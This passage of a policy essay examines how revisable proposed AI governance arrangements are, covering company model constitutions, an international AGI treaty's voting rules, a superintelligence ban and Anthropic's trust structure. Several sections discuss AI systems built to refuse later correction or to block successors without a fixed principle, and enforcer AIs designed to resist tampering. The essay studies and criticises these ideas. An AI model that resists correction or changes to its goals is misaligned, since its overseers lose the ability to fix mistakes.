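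Treaties often require notice too. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, must give three months' notice before they leave. But a government can break a treaty overnight, while the owner of a committed chip would have to wait. The closer legal counterpart is the clause of the US Constitution that nobody could amend before 1808. Its history shows both the danger of a fixed commitment and the value of an end date. Even if people knew that a chip's rules were harmful, they would have to live with them until the term ended, so terms should be short while knowledge of AI is changing quickly.

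Some of these problems would disappear if chips only produced evidence and governments decided how to respond to violations. Officials could then overlook a harmless breach or stop enforcing a foolish rule. But Aarne and Petrie point out that such an agreement could collapse very suddenly, because every country would still have many unrestricted chips.

### The principles that AI companies write

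AI companies also write rules for their models in ordinary language. Anthropic calls the document for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Developers train models to behave as these documents describe, so a revision has no effect until the company trains a model on it. Even then, the revision may not change the model's behavior, because the training sometimes fails, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

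The companies can revise the documents whenever they like, and some have done so often. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and at least four new versions in 2025. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Google's AI Principles, which are less detailed, date from 2018. In February 2025 the company removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

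Andrew Hall, a political economist who has helped to design oversight of content moderation at Meta, criticises this arrangement in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He admires Anthropic's document but denies that it is a constitution, because the company writes it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at will. Anthropic could delete the document's instruction to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic, or train Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. Bukele's allies had to replace El Salvador's constitutional judges before they could get round the limits on his power, whereas a company can retrain a single model that both carries out orders and judges whether they are legitimate.

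Hall compares Anthropic's leaders to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure that bound his successors to those values. He asks what would happen to the company's values after an IPO, a hostile takeover or a change of leadership.

Hall thinks a real constitution would need outside enforcement and an amendment process that the company did not control alone. As a modest start, he proposes an external board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days for an independent review, and an employee petition could trigger the same delay. Companies that feared falling behind could commit on the condition that their competitors accept equivalent checks.

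Hall is right that the documents offer outsiders little protection. But the company's freedom to revise them is useful, because developers are still discovering how their models misbehave and may need to correct a mistake within days. An outside veto over every revision would slow those corrections. It would be better to require the board's consent only for changes that weaken certain protections, such as human control over the model, and to let the company strengthen them immediately. The board should also decide whether a disputed change weakens a protection.

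### A promise that binds the next model

Patell and Guest describe a case where the power to revise an AI system's rules is itself dangerous. If other countries believed that the United States would soon have AI powerful enough to threaten their survival, they might attack first to prevent it. The United States would then want to promise never to use AI this way, but a promise that the next president could cancel would do little to reassure them.

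One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how American AI models should behave. The government could require a public process for changing those documents and restrict access to any model without this protection. These measures would make a change of policy slower and more visible, but still possible.

A stronger guarantee would be an AI system that refused to help threaten another country's survival, whoever asked. Patell and Guest stress that nobody can yet reliably build one. Other countries would also find it hard to verify that every known American system had the guarantee and that no secret systems existed. Even a reliable system might help develop a successor that lacked the guarantee, so each system would also have to refuse to help create such a successor.

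Such a chain would need to be extremely reliable. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on the guarantee, its chance of surviving 50 generations would be only 61 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per generation, the chance of survival would be 95 per cent.

The same reliability would make mistakes very hard to correct. Researchers often regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as essential for preventing accidents, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that their mechanism would probably suppress this ability by design. They also warn that other people could use the technique to lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. Even a well-meant principle could go wrong if, for example, developers defined sovereignty so broadly that their systems refused to assist a UN-approved mission to stop a massacre. By the time anyone noticed, engineers might depend on AI to build new models,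 and the existing systems would refuse to help build one with a narrower definition.

The guarantee might not have to be permanent. Patell and Guest point out that other countries may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes, for example because they catch up in AI. A fixed term could be enough, although a rival that expected to be just as vulnerable when the term ended might still be tempted to attack. Alternatively, the guarantee could let the protected countries release the United States by jointly signing a change. The developers could then correct an error that everyone recognised, but any country whose signature was necessary could withhold it to keep the United States at a disadvantage.

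## Plans for governing AGI and how open they are to revision

The guarantee that Patell and Guest describe would bind one country's AI systems. Other researchers have drafted whole institutions for governing AGI, including rules for changing them. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that any major new institution of this kind should be explicitly temporary, with a reauthorisation clause that works like a sunset clause.

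MacAskill's draft treaty, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the organisation's approval to train any AI model above a certain size. MacAskill expects the details to be "almost certainly off-base" but wants a concrete plan to exist in case political opinion shifts suddenly. The plan has five aims, listed roughly in order of importance, and the last is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

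### An end date with no default

The draft treaty describes itself as an interim arrangement. Its members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. It contains no rule for what happens if they fail to agree.

If the interim terms stayed in force, as Intelsat's would have, the countries that benefited most from them could put off agreeing to new ones. If the terms lapsed, as they would under a reauthorisation clause, every member could again train whatever it liked, and the race the treaty was meant to stop might resume. That would put pressure on everyone to agree, but it would also favour whichever country expected to win the race.

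The start of the five years could be disputed too. Under the draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The draft doesn't list choosing the experts as a major decision, so a simple majority could presumably choose them, and the United States would have that majority by itself. The 2045 deadline is a useful backstop because it applies without anyone having to decide what counts as AGI.

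### Counting the American votes

Members would vote in proportion to their ownership share. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that neither train large models without permission nor attack members. Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States alone could block any amendment.

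The United States should find it harder to pass an amendment. If all the equity carried votes, its 52% would be 14⅔ percentage points short of the required two-thirds, and the other founders' 15 would be just enough if they all agreed. But companies may own equity without voting. If companies own *x* points and these are excluded from the count, the American share of the vote is 52/(100 − *x*). That share reaches two-thirds when *x* is 22, and companies could buy as many as 23 points.

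| Equity that carries votes | Points | American share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% |

The other rows are possible because the draft is vague. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries in good standing that haven't joined may have no votes. In that case, companies would need to hold only 12 points for the United States to reach two-thirds. Nobody would own the 23 points for sale at first, and if unsold equity doesn't count, the United States could amend the treaty alone on the day it took effect.

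Drafters could fix this by requiring votes equal to two-thirds of all equity, including equity that carries no votes. The companies' shares would then have the same effect as votes against, like abstentions in a parliament that requires two-thirds of all its members.

The proposal's summary contains a stronger safeguard that the treaty text in the appendix omits, possibly by oversight. Under this safeguard, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would then have to persuade five other founders, and any four could block it. Without this rule, if the United States had two-thirds of the votes, it could by itself rewrite the principles the AI is trained to follow, including the one meant to stop the AI from being loyal to a single country. It could also lower the two-thirds threshold, because the draft sets no higher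 threshold for changing the amendment rule.

### What would hold the strongest member to the treaty

The summary also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to seize the project after it had built AGI. Half the computing power would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its AI models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

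These safeguards may matter more than the voting rules, because a government that controlled AGI might ignore a vote. But they have limits. A model has to be decrypted before it can run, and half the machines would be in the United States. A kill switch could stop the AI but couldn't make a government carry out an amendment.

MacAskill gives the United States a majority because it would probably dominate AI without a treaty, and concedes that the plan lets it "entrench its dominance in AI". The other founders' best chance to demand better terms is before AGI exists, when they could refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Once the United States had AGI, it might need their suppliers and engineers much less. It gave up control of Intelsat partly because other countries could have stopped cooperating. The draft schedules the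 final negotiations for a time when that threat may be much weaker.

### Fifty years of change in five

If AI fits a century's worth of change into a decade, a five-year interim term will span fifty years of change, as if people had written an institution's rules in 1976 and first reconsidered them in 2026. Jefferson thought laws should expire after 19 years, and that much change would take less than 23 months.

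MacAskill mentions the possibility of an economy that doubles in size every year. After five years it would be 32 times as large, an increase that takes about 117 years at 3 per cent annual growth. A review held after four years would miss just over half of that increase.

Shorter terms would help only if people could negotiate faster. Intelsat's permanent agreement came into force four years after its members opened their conference. At ten times the usual speed of change, those four years would bring forty years' worth of change, and the agreement would be badly out of date before it took effect. AI systems might help diplomats compare proposals and draft compromises more quickly, but voters would still need time to hear about a proposal and make up their minds.

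The calculation treats all change alike, which is its main weakness. Machines might improve a hundredfold while people's views about fairness hardly changed. In that case, rules about technical limits would need much more frequent review than rules about who may vote.

### A ban that two governments would control

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping the development of superintelligence instead of sharing it. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and think that building it with present methods could cause human extinction. The halt would last until people could build it safely, which might take decades.

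The agreement would ban anyone from training a model using more than 10^24 calculations. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would require approval and monitoring. Owners would also have to keep any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and others could join later. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be most flexible if few parties must consent to a change. For example, if each member has a veto and independently backs a good change with probability 0.7, the change passes 49 per cent of the time with two members and 17 per cent with five.

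Speed matters here because a fixed limit weakens as researchers find better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model trained at the limit after five years would be as capable as one that took 243 times as many calculations at the start. A council member that vetoed a lower limit would therefore be loosening the rule in practice. The agreement restricts research into better methods to slow this weakening, and it lets the parties change the limits later.

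A small council is more worrying when the decision is whether to lift the ban. Ending the ban too early may have irreversible results, while keeping it too long deprives people of some benefits only until it is lifted. If two governments decided they could both profit from superintelligence, they could presumably end the ban together, and the other countries would have no vote despite facing the same risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful countries to join the council, which would make such a deal less likely but also make it harder to lower the limits quickly.

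At the speed assumed above, thirty years' worth of change would occur between conferences held every three years. Most corrections would therefore have to come from the council, and so from whichever governments had seats on it.

### The trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors

Companies face the same questions about who controls them. Andrew Hall asked what would happen to an AI company's values after it went public, and Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual structure intended to protect the company's mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes most of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

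The trust's original amendment rules were quite flexible. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders. Until the trust could elect most of the directors, the trustees could also agree to a change with the directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make changes without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them. The required supermajority would grow over time, to reflect experience and the greater need for commitment as the technology became more powerful.

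A rising amendment threshold makes sense if most design mistakes show up early. Founders can correct them easily while the threshold is low, and the higher threshold later protects the trust from investors who want to get rid of it. But more powerful AI may reveal problems that nobody could have noticed before, and by then the threshold would be at its highest.

It is less clear how people could change the trust after the listing. The trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the company's charter at that time, stockholders could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished agreement. An institution with a secret amendment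 rule isn't fully revisable in the sense used here, because most of the people it affects don't know the procedure.

The listing also gave employees a role. When the trust chooses one "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust elects four directors and the founders can elect three, so if the employees side with the founders, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven. This may be what Mowshowitz means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) by saying that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that can call the employee vote.

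Once most of the founders have left and their special stock has gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. If one group faces election each year, an investor would need at least two elections to replace a majority. That would make a hostile takeover harder, but it would also slow down shareholders who wanted to correct a mistake. The filing also provides for the trust's special stock to disappear, with the aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

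Formal powers may not determine the outcome. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. Anthropic's employees would at least have a recognised procedure for part of such a dispute. But employees who own shares have a financial interest in how they vote, while the public, whom the trust is meant to protect, has no vote, and the trustees choose their own successors.

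### Locking in only the prevention of lock-in

All these designs entrench something, so their designers need a way to decide what to entrench. Toby Ord has suggested that the only thing people should lock in is the prevention of lock-in. An institution built on this idea would prevent anyone from making a permanent choice for everyone else, but it would leave other questions open. The principle resembles Holmes's argument that binding one generation may protect the choices of the next.

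The aim of preventing lock-in is a good guide to which rules deserve the strongest protection, but it is hard to turn into a rule because officials would first have to know what counts as lock-in. Under Finnveden and colleagues' predictive definition, they would have to treat even a settled and freely reached consensus against slavery as a threat. Ord's definition avoids this problem, but officials would then have to judge what future people would be able to do.

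Enforcement is a greater difficulty, because a body that could stop every government and company from locking in its own values would need enormous power, and somebody might capture it. Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), writes that controlling any enforcer strong enough to be credible becomes "the highest-stakes game in town". Moorhouse thinks the risk of capture could be much smaller if AI systems designed jointly by rival countries ran the enforcer, since each country could check the systems' aims. But people who later found a mistake in those aims might be unable to correct it, because the systems would be designed to resist tampering.

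Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which people would be safe from catastrophe and could work out what a good future looks like before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, object that society would keep changing in the meantime. Even at 3 per cent annual growth, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. Preventing such changes until the reflection ended might require bans on settling space or developing AI, and a powerful enforcer to uphold them.

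The objection works against a plan to freeze society, but Ord's principle doesn't require one. An economy can grow a great deal without anyone losing the power to change its laws. The hard cases are changes that are both profitable and permanent, such as a claim to own other star systems. Postponing these changes means losing some growth, but allowing them may let the first people to arrive keep what they take.

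### Agreements that only work early

Moorhouse gives a different reason not to postpone every permanent choice. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract signed before lightning strikes the house, but not from one signed afterwards.

Moorhouse's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, it would regard this gamble as no better than a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is 100 times the loser's share and one hundredth of the winner's. An agreement to split the future equally would give each country 5,000.

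The opportunity for a deal disappears as it becomes clearer which side will win. In Moorhouse's example, a side with a 95 per cent chance of winning would refuse an equal split, because the gamble is worth about 6,300 guaranteed units to it. An equal split is acceptable to both sides only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. The deal would also have to still bind both countries after one discovered that it was ahead, because if that country could then cancel the agreement, the other would have no insurance.

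A power-sharing deal between two countries might still be open to revision if both had to consent to any change. They could correct a mistake that harmed them both, but neither could leave the deal just because its prospects had improved. A bad term that favoured one of them would be very hard to remove. People in other countries, and later generations everywhere, would also have to live with a division of resources they had no say in.

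Moorhouse considers an initial fixed-term agreement covering only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with new negotiations to follow. As the term neared its end, each country might race to improve its bargaining position, and the agreement could unravel before it expired. If one country had become much stronger, the new terms would reflect that and remove much of the insurance. The draft AGI treaty has the same weakness, because every member would know that the treaty's terms were due for replacement within five years of AGI.

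Moorhouse's other examples are private deals. One person might agree to give up future wealth in some circumstances in return for more in others, or two people might bet on which moral theory a trusted AI would eventually endorse. These deals are risky because people may sign away resources before they understand what those resources are worth. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most people were short of money and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

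Moorhouse suggests two safeguards to keep early deals from locking in the whole future. The first is for parties to agree in advance to cancel a deal if a future AI system judges that it was unwise given what they knew when they signed. The AI would have to distinguish mistakes from bad luck, since a homeowner who buys fire insurance hasn't made a mistake just because the house never burns down. The second is a cap, perhaps 10 per cent, on the share of anyone's future resources that early deals could commit. A cap is cruder but more dependable, because it limits the damage even if nobody can agree on which deals were mistakes.

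Moorhouse prefers deals between major powers to private ones, but admits that deals between major powers are the hardest to achieve. The preference is reasonable because dividing resources between two powers would leave two societies that could learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a race might leave only one. The case for letting individuals bet their future wealth on moral theories is weaker, since the gains are smaller and many people would decide before thinking it through.

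### Can ordinary democracy correct the errors?

Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI calls for radically new institutions. They argue that markets and democracy, with some reforms, will remain the best way to run a society even in the far future. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond to them.

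Goldstein and Salib's argument about error correction bears most directly on revisability. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and losers accept defeat because they expect to have other chances to win. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Democracies can also change their own methods, such as by amending the constitution or adopting a new voting system. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will matter more in future, when people will be less certain which policies work and a dictator might live for a very long time.

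Goldstein and Salib also question how lock-in would come about. Finnveden and colleagues' argument depends on a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, and Goldstein and Salib point out that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create one, when they can already use contracts and legislation to make commitments of various strengths.

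This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats lock-in as a purely technical question, but the plans above suggest why frightened democracies might accept a concentration of power that they would normally refuse. Under MacAskill's plan, democracies would give a single project at least a temporary monopoly on AGI because they fear a dangerous race and want time to make the technology safe. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, governments would police AI research around the world because they fear extinction. Neither plan would create a dominant institution straight away, but the concentration of power could be hard to undo later.

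The argument also does more to show that democracy is valuable than that it will survive. Elected politicians can weaken the means of correction while still holding elections, as they did in El Salvador and Hungary.

Elections may also be too slow. If AI made everything move ten times faster, the four years between elections would bring forty years' worth of change. American democracy took 23 years to reverse the Supreme Court's decision on child labour. Voters might not have that long to correct a mistake about AGI, even if they noticed it immediately.

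Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically". Their main example is voting by AI systems. Copying an AI is much cheaper than raising a child, and its maker can choose its political preferences. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could buy an election. They suggest that AI systems built to serve particular people might have no vote, since their votes would only duplicate their owners' votes. Constitutions could also change how votes count, or prevent ordinary majorities from making some decisions.

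Whether these changes work could depend on their order. If AI systems received votes first, they or their owners might soon control more than a third of the votes, and could then block any amendment that needed two-thirds.
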